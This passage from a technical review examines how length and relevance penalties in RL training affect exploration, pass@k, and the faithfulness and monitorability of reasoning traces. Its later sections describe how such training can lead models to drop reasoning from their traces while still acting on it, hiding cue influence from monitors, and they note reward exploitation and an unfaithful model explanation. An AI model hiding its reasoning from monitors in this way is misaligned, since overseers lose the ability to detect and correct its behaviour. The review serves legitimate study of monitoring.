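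Peng and colleagues tested whether their models could still recover from a bad start. They collected responses whose first thought was wrong, according to a judge model, and had each model continue from that thought. Accuracy rose from 13.2% to 20.3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 23.5% to 26.6% for Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that training had not simply locked the models into their first idea. The length limit could again account for some of the improvement, and the test does not show whether the models became better at choosing when to switch.

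CLORE and dynamic rollout editing are less exposed to this problem because they run alongside reinforcement learning, in which failed rollouts still count against the model. Their edits have a related weakness, though. Both methods use the answer key to decide which edits to accept, but the edits mostly remove the checks that the model would use to judge its own answers when it is in use and has no answer key.

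*SmartSwitch* makes the decision during generation instead. When the model changes direction, a process reward model scores the abandoned thought. If the score is above 0.7, the system rewinds to the end of that thought and adds a prompt to explore it further. Otherwise the switch stands. The paper reports that QwQ-32B improved from 63.3% to 73.3% on the 2025 AIME. It describes its scores as averages over 32 responses per question, but all ten AIME scores with the method equal a whole number of correct answers out of 30, which would be very unlikely for such averages. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but the design can either keep or reverse a switch, unlike pairs built only from successful continuations.

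## How a penalty can suppress useful exploration

A penalty on reasoning can make a model lose its ability to solve hard questions. Traces that try a second approach are usually longer, so a length penalty discourages the words that introduce one, and rollouts for the same question become more alike. Correct solutions that depend on changing approach become rarer. Once they stop appearing in the rollouts, training cannot reward them and make them more likely again.

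In the race puzzle, a model that starts by wrongly assuming Ana came first may fail to drop that assumption if training has made the word "alternatively" improbable. A step-level penalty carries the same risk when its labels mark justified changes of approach as errors. However, most of the direct evidence concerns length penalties in small open models that solve mathematics problems.

### How accuracy can rise while pass@k falls

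Suppose a direct approach can solve 80% of the questions on a test, and the other 20% require a second approach. The invented figures below describe a model before and after training with a penalty.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions: chance of a correct answer | 70% | 85% |
| Hard questions: chance of trying the second approach | 30% | 2% |
| Hard questions: chance that the second approach works | 50% | 50% |
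| Hard questions: chance of a correct answer | 15% | 1% |
| Pass@1 on the whole test | 59.0% | 68.2% |
| Pass@16 on the whole test | 98.5% | 83.0% |

The model is as good at the second approach as before, but rarely tries it. Single-try accuracy rises by nine points because most of the questions are easy, while pass@16 falls by more than 15 points.

Pass@16 also matters for training because, on a hard question, it equals the chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one correct answer to learn from. Here that chance drops from 93% to 15%. At 15%, the model can still recover, because GRPO gives a single correct rollout in a group of 16 a large advantage of about 3.9. If each rollout's chance of being correct fell to 0.01%, only about one group in 600 would contain a correct answer.

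Reinforcement learning can produce this pattern without any length penalty. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with plain GRPO. Its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 10.7% to 12.5%, but its pass@32 fell from 43.3% to 33.3%, or from 13 questions to 10. On the 2025 AIME, pass@32 rose from 30.0% to 36.7%. Because ordinary training can also lower pass@32, a fair test of a length penalty needs to compare the penalised model with one that received the same training without the penalty, rather than with the base model.

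### When the only correct rollout is also the longest

*Kimi k1.5* uses a length score, weighted by β, that runs from 0.5 for the shortest rollout in a group to −0.5 for the longest. The score can lower the reward for a wrong answer but never raise it. Suppose only one of eight rollouts is correct, and it is also the longest, at 5,000 tokens. One wrong rollout has 4,000 tokens, and the other six have between 1,000 and 3,000.

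| Rollouts | Advantage, no length score | Reward, β = 1 | Advantage, β = 1 | Reward, β = 2 | Advantage, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | +2.65 | 0.50 | +2.40 | 0 | +0.38 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −0.38 | −0.25 | −1.44 | −0.50 | −2.65 |
| Six wrong, 1,000 to 3,000 tokens | −0.38 | 0 | −0.16 | 0 | +0.38 |

With a weight of 1, the correct rollout scores 0.5 and the shortest wrong one scores 0, and the correct rollout keeps most of its advantage after normalisation. With a weight of 2, both score 0, so training reinforces six short wrong answers as strongly as the correct one. It discourages only the long failed attempt, which may have come closest to the correct route. With a weight above 2, the correct rollout scores below the short wrong ones.

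*ERR+* (2026) also lets length lower a wrong answer's reward but never raise it. It measures length in standard deviations from the group average and caps the length bonus or penalty at a fixed α. A correct answer therefore always scores higher than a wrong one, as long as α is smaller than the gap between their basic rewards.

A penalty measured against the median length of the correct rollouts, as in the SWAP method of Li and colleagues, leaves the lone correct rollout untouched, because its own length is the median. The problem with a median appears on easier questions. Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, gave correct rollouts a reward of 1 if they were no longer than the median correct one and 1 − λ if they were longer, while wrong rollouts got 0. If q is the fraction of correct rollouts that earn the full reward, the longer correct ones get a negative advantage whenever the group's success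 rate p satisfies

p > (1 − λ) / (1 − λ(1 − q))

When λ and q are both 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. For example, if 12 of 16 rollouts are correct, the six shorter correct ones earn 1, the six longer correct ones earn 0.5, and the four incorrect ones earn 0. The average reward is 0.56, so training makes the six longer correct solutions less probable, even if their reasoning is sound.

Vollmer saw accuracy fall in a 10-billion-parameter model as more of its questions passed this threshold. Between steps 50 and 78 of training, its score fell from 42.4% to 24.2% on the February 2026 HMMT, a mathematics competition, and from 41.4% to 34.3% on a graduate-level science test. The proposed fix replaces any negative advantage of a correct rollout with zero. Vollmer used it in later training runs on other kinds of tasks but did not rerun the affected model, so there is no direct evidence that it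 would have prevented the decline.

### Penalty strength, entropy and pass@16

Luo and colleagues tested whether protecting exploration on hard questions allows a model to write less without losing accuracy. Their method, CEEH, keeps a running estimate of the model's accuracy on each training question and treats a question as hard if its estimate is below the average for the dataset. Training encourages varied token choices more strongly on hard questions. One version adds an entropy term to the loss, with five times the usual weight on hard questions. The other adds a bonus to the advantages of high-entropy tokens, on hard questions only.

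CEEH also has a length penalty, which compares each correct response with the shortest correct response to that question so far. The penalty applies only when the model is doing better on the question than its running estimate.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 5,000 mathematics problems. They compared CEEH with a method that only adds a length penalty, averaging results over six mathematics benchmarks.

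| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 pass@16 | AIME 2025 pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 6,597 | 50.6% | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| Length penalty only | 69.8% | 5,778 | 50.2% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| CEEH, entropy in the advantage | 71.3% | 4,698 | 53.5% | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| CEEH, entropy in the loss | 71.3% | 4,135 | 53.8% | 80.0% | 70.0% |

CEEH gave shorter and slightly more accurate responses than the length penalty alone. However, the two methods use different length penalties and also treat entropy differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of protecting exploration.

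Luo and colleagues' results are too weak to support their claim that the length penalty alone "consistently degrades" pass@k. Pass@16 fell on three of the six benchmarks and stayed the same on the others. Two of the drops were 0.2 points, and the third, on the 2024 AIME, amounted to one question. The table also includes no model trained by reinforcement learning without a length penalty, so ordinary training could have caused even these small losses.

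A stronger penalty lowered policy entropy throughout training in both versions of CEEH. These runs all included the entropy term, so they don't show how far entropy would fall without that protection. Doubling the penalty also lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME by 2.9 points in one version and 2.1 in the other, and shortened responses by only 2% to 5%.

A badly chosen setting can do much more damage. In *ExpThink* (2026), the harshest setting cut responses from about 7,600 tokens to fewer than 500 within 100 steps. Accuracy on the 2023 AMC, another mathematics competition, fell from about 55% to below 35%. A milder setting shortened responses to about 2,600 tokens while accuracy rose above 65%.

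### How GRPO's update limit affects transition words

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) traced part of the damage to the training algorithm rather than the penalty. They set a hard budget of 4,000 tokens, the same kind of limit used in ThinkPrune.

GRPO divides each token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. Once this ratio passes a limit, such as 1.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update. The limit mostly affects rare tokens, because a token that started at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, while one that started at 0.9 has a ratio of only 1.11 even if its probability rises to 1.

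In the DLER experiments, only about 1% of tokens hit one of GRPO's clipping limits, but many of them were transition words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". GRPO could therefore stop reinforcing a transition word even when the change of approach it introduced led to a correct answer. Raising the upper limit kept these tokens in the update, and entropy recovered after an initial fall.

The researchers also normalised advantages over the whole batch and dropped questions on which all 16 rollouts earned the same reward. At the start of training, the token limit had left almost half the questions with no rewarded rollouts.

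With all three changes, the average response length of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 68.0% to 69.7%. Its correct responses on the 2024 AIME contained an average of 28 transition words, down from 85 before training.

The trained model nevertheless seems to solve a narrower range of questions for a given number of attempts. The 7-billion-parameter model needed 256 responses per question to reach a pass@k of 83.3% on the 2024 AIME, while the original needed 16. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 128 responses to reach 80.0% after training, up from 64 before. Liu and colleagues present these results as an efficiency gain, because the trained 7-billion-parameter model generated its 256 short responses in 85 seconds, while the original took 221 seconds to generate 16 long ones.

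That is an advantage for someone who can easily check many answers. But it also means coverage can shrink even when single-try accuracy and entropy don't fall. The test has 30 questions, so one or two could account for much of the difference, and there is again no model trained without the length limit for comparison.

### Exploration within a trace on hard problems

Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, give a simple reason why trying several approaches in one trace should help. If each attempt fails with probability p, and the model always recognises a correct answer, the chance of success after k independent attempts is

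1 − pᵏ

If each attempt fails independently with probability p = 0.8, a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of five succeeds 67% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 89% of the time. A penalty that cut the number of attempts from ten to five would lower accuracy by 22 percentage points.

Extra attempts help much less if the model can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Setlur and colleagues compared two tasks for a 3-billion-parameter model. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In multiplication of long numbers, the model was poor at checking its own work. Longer token budgets in training steadily improved performance on Countdown, but the gains on multiplication soon levelled off. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples that checked intermediate results, it benefited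 from longer budgets on multiplication too.

They also tested what makes models explore. Ordinary GRPO lowers the probability of every token in a wrong trace, including the token that ends the response. Some of that token's lost probability moves to tokens that continue the response, such as "Wait". When the researchers removed the updates from wrong traces, entropy collapsed, the number of attempts in each Countdown trace stopped growing and accuracy was lower. Training on failed rollouts therefore helps teach a model to keep searching, and penalizing the length of those rollouts discourages that search.

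Token budgets can also suppress useful exploration. A model trained on easy mathematics questions with a 4,000-token budget had the best accuracy when tested at that length, but it did not improve when allowed 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. A model trained with an 8,000-token budget made better use of the extra length. But training on hard questions with the 8,000-token budget suppressed the long traces those questions needed.

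The researchers therefore trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy questions with 8,000 tokens and then on harder ones with 16,000. On the 2025 AIME, single-try accuracy rose from 35.5% to 43.8% and pass@32 rose from 65.2% to 67.2%. The gain in pass@32 is less than one question, but coverage did not shrink as accuracy improved. The experiments on individual parts of the method are better evidence that exploration caused the gains than this before-and-after comparison.

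### Why more randomness is not enough

Even if low entropy stops a model from exploring, raising it may not help the model solve hard problems. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on problems that a 4-billion-parameter model almost never solved, even in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning eventually produced some correct rollouts on about 6% of them. An entropy bonus did no better, and entropy grew until the model's output was close to random. Raising GRPO's upper limit, as DLER does, also increased entropy without making more problems solvable. Training directly for pass@k made the results worse.

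Adding easier problems to the training set didn't help either. The model improved quickly on those, but its progress on the hard ones levelled off sooner than when it trained on hard problems alone.

Qu and colleagues got better results by putting the opening of a human-written solution into some of the prompts. This helped the model find correct answers that training could reinforce, and part of that ability carried over to the same problems without the hint. The model solved 10% more of the hard training problems, measured by pass@16. On standard competition benchmarks, it reached up to 58% at pass@1 and 83% at pass@16, compared with 48% and 77% for the untrained model.

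These results are consistent with the case for protecting exploration. Keeping entropy up can preserve a route that the model takes in 15% of its attempts, but it can't create one that the model never takes. Entropy protection is therefore a reasonable safeguard against damage from a penalty, but a poor way to extend what a model can do.

Long traces make an entropy bonus especially risky. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, point out that Qwen2.5-7B chooses from about 152,000 tokens at each position, but that on average fewer than five have a probability above one in a million. An entropy bonus pushes probability towards all the others at every position. If it moved just 0.1% of the probability to nonsensical tokens, an 8,000-token trace would contain eight of them on average, and the model would have to continue reasoning after each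 one.

Hu and colleagues add a random number from a small set to half the training prompts. They train the model to be confident when given any particular number but to stay fairly varied without one, so that variety comes from differences between whole traces. Across four models, this raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME by 1.7 to 4.2 points over plain GRPO. They did not test it with a length penalty.

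### Penalising only correct traces

The simplest safeguard is to leave the length of wrong traces out of the reward, so that the model loses nothing by trying longer on a question it cannot yet solve. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a common version, which Arora and Zanette proposed in 2025. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

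R = c (1 − α f)

where f rises from 0 to 1 as the response gets longer relative to other correct responses to the same question. Every correct answer outscores every wrong one as long as α is no greater than 1, however long it is.

Penalising every reasoning trace for its length can severely reduce accuracy. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) subtracted 0.005 per token from the reward of a 1-billion-parameter model, whether or not the answer was correct. Within 50 training steps, the average response to school arithmetic problems fell from 78 tokens to 29 and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. This is an extreme case because the penalty was strong and the responses were already short. JET provides a fairer test of limiting the length reward to correct answers, and found that doing so improved accuracy and shortened responses.

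Exempting wrong answers from a length penalty isn't enough by itself to protect accuracy. Luo and colleagues compared CEEH with Arora and Zanette's length-only method, which already exempts wrong answers, and the length-only method's average accuracy still fell slightly. *Learning When to Stop* (2025), which trained a model to reason in hidden states rather than text, also found that penalising only correct responses could reduce accuracy. It therefore rewards longer correct responses, instead of penalising them, when too few responses in a group are correct.

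*Think Right* (2025) reports that simply favouring shorter rollouts sharply reduced accuracy. It instead gives only correct answers a length reward, which declines gradually around the median length, so a slightly longer solution loses little of it.

### Relaxing the penalty on hard questions

This safeguard has the best-controlled evidence. Pardinas and colleagues trained the same 15-billion-parameter model with either a fixed length penalty or one that weakens as a question's solve rate falls, and kept the rest of the training the same.

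| Benchmark | No reinforcement learning | Fixed penalty | Relaxed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3%, 16,600 tokens | 71.7%, 11,100 | 78.3%, 11,300 |
| Graduate-level science | 68.8%, 10,500 tokens | 68.9%, 4,500 | 69.8%, 5,800 |
| General knowledge | 76.4%, 3,500 tokens | 75.6%, 1,500 | 77.3%, 1,900 |
| Coding | 61.4%, 14,900 tokens | 67.7%, 7,000 | 70.8%, 7,400 |

The relaxed penalty gave higher accuracy on all four benchmarks. On the AIME, it gained 6.6 points over the fixed penalty with only 2% more tokens. Most of the extra tokens went to the questions that the fixed-penalty model found hardest, where accuracy rose from 10% to 22%. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because the researchers selected these questions for the fixed-penalty model's low scores, but this selection doesn't affect the overall gain.

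Both versions applied the full penalty to wrong answers, so the relaxed version did not protect long failed attempts. The results come from one base model and measure single-try accuracy, so they don't show whether coverage improved.

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule for a model that judges computer programs and writes inputs that make faulty ones fail. They subtract 0.6 from a rollout's reward only if it scored at least 0.9, was longer than three quarters of the top-scoring rollouts, and belonged to a group in which at least a quarter of the rollouts shared the top score. Because of the last condition, a lone success in a group of eight would not be penalized. Deng and colleagues did not test the conditions separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

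### Protecting uncertain tokens

CEEH protects entropy on selected questions, while Yeo and colleagues protect it at selected tokens. They took failed traces, chose points where the model had been either confident or uncertain about its next words, and sampled 64 continuations from each. Qwen3-4B-Base reached the correct answer in 16.3% of continuations from uncertain points and 7.0% of those from confident points. The figures for the 8-billion-parameter version were 15.9% and 3.2%. A penalty spread evenly over a failed trace therefore also falls on the uncertain points, where the model was more likely to recover.

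Their method, EAPO, shifts the penalty towards confident tokens. The weight of each token is proportional to

exp(κ s h)

where s is +1 for a successful rollout and −1 for a failed one, h is the token's entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, and κ sets the strength of the effect. With κ at 1, the most uncertain token in a failed rollout takes only 37% as much of the penalty as the most confident one. In successful rollouts the order reverses, so the uncertain choices that worked get the most credit.

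On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-4B-Base reached an average accuracy of 20.2% and a pass@32 of 53.3% with EAPO, compared with 12.5% and 33.3% with plain GRPO. The gains were much smaller for Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to write long traces. Its accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.5%, and its pass@32 rose by one question, from 83.3% to 86.7%. None of these runs included a length penalty, so it is not yet known whether EAPO would offset the damage from one.

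### Introducing the penalty late

*Kimi k1.5* adds its length score only after an initial period of training, so that the model can discover how to solve problems before training pushes it to be brief. No published experiment seems to compare adding the score early with adding it late in otherwise identical runs.

Indirect evidence gives some reason to doubt that starting the penalty later is better. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that shorter rollouts in a group were more often correct early in training, which suggests that some of the model's reasoning was unnecessary. This link weakened as training under the penalty continued, and further shortening was more likely to remove useful reasoning. When the penalty starts late, the model also already solves more of its training questions, and Vollmer's calculation shows that a penalty based on the median starts to discourage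 sound but longer solutions when success rates are high.

Turning the penalty off again may matter more than choosing when to start it. In one run, Deng and colleagues applied their penalty at every step, and the median response shrank from 25,900 tokens to 17,200 and then 12,900. The share of faulty programs for which the model found a failing input peaked at 62.3% when the median was 17,200, then fell to 59.1% as responses shortened further. The median number of turns with tool use also fell, from 10 to 7.

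Training therefore alternated between periods with and without the penalty. Some length control was still useful because, without it, more than a quarter of rollouts eventually failed to finish, almost all due to timeouts. A developer could alternate in the same way by tracking accuracy and pass@k on held-out questions and suspending the penalty when either begins to fall.

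## Effects on how well the reasoning can be read and monitored

People read reasoning traces to find out why a model acted as it did. An automated monitor, usually another language model, can do this at scale and flag traces that show an intention to cheat or cause harm. Training that changes what a model writes could undermine both uses, even if accuracy and pass@k do not fall, because a line of reasoning can disappear from the trace and still influence the answer.

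In the pencil question, rollout C "adjusted" the box size to 10 because the shop opened in 1987. The answer was wrong, but anyone reading the trace could see why. A penalty on irrelevant material might teach the model to ignore the year, as the developer intends. It might instead teach the model to multiply 10 by 7 without mentioning the year, which would hide the cause of the error. In mathematics, the outcome reward discourages this because the answer is still wrong. It does not discourage hidden reliance on a misleading feature when that feature happens to lead to the right answer, or when there is no answer key.

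### The case for leaving traces alone

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why reasoning traces are informative. On hard tasks, a model has to write down intermediate results because its network can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence without them. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to. Training on outcomes alone puts no direct pressure on the model to make its trace look good, so the trace can contain remarks that a final answer would not, such as "Let's hack".

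Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding or penalising reasoning traces to make them shorter, use only valid steps or avoid offensive content may make them reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. But they don't rule out such training, since it might also make models reason more safely, and they accept that a large gain in safety could justify a small loss of monitorability.

OpenAI's stricter policy is to avoid grading traces during reinforcement learning, because models can stop stating the reasoning that training penalises and still act on it. In 2026, OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded traces while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an outside group, mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences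 of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

Anthropic made a similar mistake in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that this significantly reduces confidence that the model's traces would reveal an intention to misbehave. Both cases are weak evidence about the effects of deliberate penalties. In OpenAI's runs, the graders could see the traces while scoring responses, which probably puts less pressure on the traces than penalizing particular steps would.

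*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model given only the text cannot distinguish the reasoning that produced an answer from a justification written to fit it. When a judge model of this kind applies the penalty, its relevance scores therefore reward traces that look relevant, whether or not they produced the answer.

### Pressure on length and pressure on content

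Unlike a length penalty, which applies to all text, a content penalty targets certain kinds. For example, *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) lowers the reward for sentences that closely resemble earlier ones, and *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) separately penalizes reasoning that stops progressing and text after the correct answer. A penalty on irrelevant steps could go further by discouraging a model from mentioning a feature that should not have affected its answer, and monitors often look for such mentions.

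Length pressure could also remove admissions that a hint influenced the answer, because they use tokens and rarely help the model reach that answer. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, ask when developers can safely train on reasoning traces. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that Kaufmann's team predicted that length penalties reduce monitorability, and confirmed this in toy tasks with a penalty on reasoning above a fixed length.

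The outcome reward and the penalty conflict when a model earns the reward through reasoning that the penalty discourages. The model can then keep the reward and avoid the penalty only by doing that reasoning without writing it down, which would hide it from monitors. A digression that plays no part in the answer doesn't create this conflict, because the model can drop it. Penalties on harmless digressions should therefore be safer than penalties on misleading reasoning that still earns the outcome reward, though a judge model may not be able to tell the two apart.

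Evidence from less artificial tasks is mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although the models learned to exploit the reward by reasoning in Chinese.

### Measuring what a trace reveals

Faithfulness is how well a trace reflects what actually determined the answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test whether an explanation helps to predict the model's behaviour. A second model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question. It predicts the answer to the new question, once without the explanation and once with it. If its accuracy is a₀ without the explanation and a₁ with it, the faithfulness score is

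F = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

An explanation that raises a predictor's accuracy from 68% to 78% provides 10 of the 32 points still available and scores about 31%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly drawn from real records that differed in at most two features. The models' explanations scored between 11% and 37%, so they helped but did not correct most of the predictor's errors. Some were seriously misleading. In one moral dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

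Monitorability is how well an outside reader can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from the trace. A common test adds a cue to the question, such as "most of your colleagues believe that A is correct", and asks a monitor whether the cue influenced the answer. Some responses would have given the cued answer anyway. If the model gives it at a rate of p₁ with the cue and p₀ without, the share of cued answers that the cue caused is at least

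R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the monitor flags a share T of the cued answers, the detection rate is D = min(1, T/R). The overall score is D√(S₀S₁), where S₀ is the share of responses the monitor correctly leaves unflagged when the prompt lacks the cue, and S₁ is the same share when the prompt contains the cue but the model gives another answer.

Suppose the cue raises the rate of the cued answer from 20% to 50%, so R is 0.6, and the monitor flags 45% of the cued answers. D is then 0.75. If S₀ is 0.95 and S₁ is 0.90, the overall score is 0.69.

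Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Be Monitored* that D is only an upper bound on how often the monitor catches answers that the cue caused, because the monitor may also flag answers the model would have given anyway. The lower bound is (T + R − 1)/R, or zero if that is negative. In the example, the lower bound is 0.08, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from 8% to 75%. The two bounds are equal when the model never gives the cued answer without the cue.

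Scoring the text directly takes fewer resources. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a judge model to rate legibility (whether a person can follow the trace) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer) from 0 to 4. A trace written entirely in a different language from the prompt scores 0 for legibility. A confused trace that contains nothing about the final answer can still score 4 for legibility, so a high legibility score alone does not show that a trace is informative.

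### Faithfulness under three length methods

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems with each of three methods: a fixed budget (ThinkPrune), a target length in the prompt (L1) and a reward based on length relative to other rollouts (from *Kimi k1.5*). They tested L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which gave 15 combinations of model and training setup. They measured faithfulness with Mayne and colleagues' method on seven datasets, six of which ask for a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes.

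The table gives the faithfulness score, followed in brackets by consistency, the share of ten repeated answers that match the model's most common one.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% (89.1%) | 29.8% (90.9%) | 38.4% (91.9%) |
| Fixed budget | 29.0% (87.9%) | 29.6% (91.3%) | 38.5% (91.5%) |
| Relative length reward | 23.0% (84.9%) | 33.1% (90.9%) | 29.7% (88.8%) |
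| Target of 512 tokens | 24.6% (88.0%) | 30.6% (89.4%) | 21.5% (84.7%) |
| Target of 1,000 tokens | 24.3% (87.1%) | 26.4% (89.3%) | 21.3% (84.4%) |
| Target of 3,000 tokens | 26.4% (86.2%) | 25.3% (87.8%) | 20.3% (83.2%) |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but shorter traces were not always less faithful. Among the exceptions, the fixed budget shortened traces by 42% on Qwen3-8B and 29% on Olmo3-7B with almost no change in the faithfulness score. The relative length reward shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, and the score rose by 3.3 points.

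Most of the losses came from less consistent answers rather than from missing information in the traces. If a model gives one answer to a question 60% of the time, no explanation can help a predictor be right more often than that. Lewis-Lim and colleagues calculated the highest score that consistency would allow in each setting, and the drop in this maximum explained more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 cases. Across all settings, changes in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency but only 0.46 with changes in length.

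Training made Olmo3-7B's diabetes predictions less consistent with its reasoning traces. Before training, the model answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. After training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of samples for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones. It still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk in its traces, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. Faithfulness on this dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. In other cases, training made answers more consistent with the traces. For example, L1 raised Qwen3-4B's faithfulness by around 20 points on a bank marketing dataset.

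Training often made the traces more misleading when a change to the question also changed the model's answer. In these cases, the original models' traces already lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points, and training lowered it by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. An explanation matters most when the answer changes, because the predictor can't succeed by assuming that it will stay the same.

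The count of 11 out of 15 overstates how widespread the loss of faithfulness was. L1 accounts for eight of the 11 losses, and its three targets are three ways of prompting the same trained model. The other two methods lowered faithfulness in three of six cases. L1 also lowered Olmo3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 92% to 67%, even with a target of 3,000 tokens, and the model's traces averaged only about 1,400. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not train a model on the same problems without length pressure, so some of the lost consistency may come from the mathematics training itself.

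### Monitorability under heavy compression

Monitorability declined less. In one test, the prompt revealed a user's views directly or through material such as emails, and the monitor had to detect whether the model had adapted its advice to suit those views. No trained model's monitorability score was more than 0.08 below that of its starting version, even with reasoning traces up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still began by summarising the user's profile and connecting it to the answer.

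The other test added to medical questions a sentence that named a wrong option as the common diagnosis or the choice of most colleagues. Scores fell by 0.1 or less in most settings, but the 512-token target lowered every model's score by more than 0.2, including Qwen3-4B's from 0.87 to 0.62. The drop depended on how much training had shortened the traces relative to the original model's, not on their final length. Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces with the 512-token target than Qwen3-8B did with the fixed budget, but it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

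The compressed traces hid the cue's influence in two ways. On Qwen3-8B, the monitor classified the model as having ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6%. On Qwen3-4B, the share of such responses whose trace mentioned the cue only as agreeing with a clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%. The monitor was instructed not to count these cases as detections. A monitor that flagged any mention of the cue would catch them but would probably also raise more false alarms.

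The medical cues name a wrong option that the model would probably seldom choose without them, so Fu and colleagues' upper and lower bounds should be fairly close for that test. A model might easily agree with a user's views without knowing them, so the first test could overstate detection by more.

A stable score also doesn't mean the model resists the cue as well as before. On Olmo3-7B, the relative length reward increased the effect of the "common diagnosis" cue on the answer by 15 percentage points. All of these tests use short questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues could not test long tasks with hidden objectives, where monitoring may matter most, because even 32-billion-parameter models failed the available tasks too often.

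Measures of the text itself show a steadier loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, with a length penalty on correct answers. They combined legibility and coverage into one score out of 4. On a graduate-level science test, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 steps and 3.48 after 200. It also fell on mathematics and general knowledge. This is compatible with Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results, because one sentence is enough to disclose that a model followed a cue, while full coverage requires every important step, and compression removes some of them.

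### The case for changing what traces say

Reasoning traces can also become less informative when training rewards only the final answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut each trace off at successive points and measured how far the probability of the final answer was from its value after the full trace. An average difference near zero means that the answer was effectively fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks with only an outcome reward, the average difference fell on 19 of them. Adding rewards for a larger difference and for traces that let another model work out the answer improved both properties and left accuracy about the same.

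However, that measure would be a poor test of a relevance penalty. A long digression at the start of a trace, while the model is still unsure of the answer, would raise the average difference, whereas a redundant check at the end would lower it.

Anwar and colleagues rewarded reasoning traces for being informative about the output. They compared the probability of each output after its own trace with its average probability after the other traces sampled for the same question. They then concentrated training on the least informative traces. When they applied this method to the model after 200 steps of length training, it recovered 56% of the lost score on the science test and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost score. Fu and colleagues instead trained models to describe how a cue affected them. This generally improved both the upper-bound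 and lower-bound scores for monitorability, but in one case the upper-bound score rose by 12 points while the lower-bound score fell by 6.

These methods reward a model for revealing more, which is close to the opposite of penalising what it says. The argument for penalties is that irrelevant text makes reasoning harder to read. Emmons and colleagues found some support for this. Where legibility fell short, the judge often described the reasoning as repetitive, circular or convoluted, though the strong models they tested scored above 95% for both legibility and coverage on hard problems. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) also found that training only for correct answers reduced the legibility of traces by about 2 points.

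CLORE, which trains on edited traces, is the most direct attempt to clean traces up. Wu and colleagues found that it reduced repetition, illegible or irrelevant text, and the share of text that came after the answer. The resulting traces are probably easier to read, but the measurements don't show whether they still reveal what determined the answer. For example, after the edit that removed the code check and its rounding mismatch, a reader wouldn't know that the model had doubted its answer.

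### The missing test of relevance penalties

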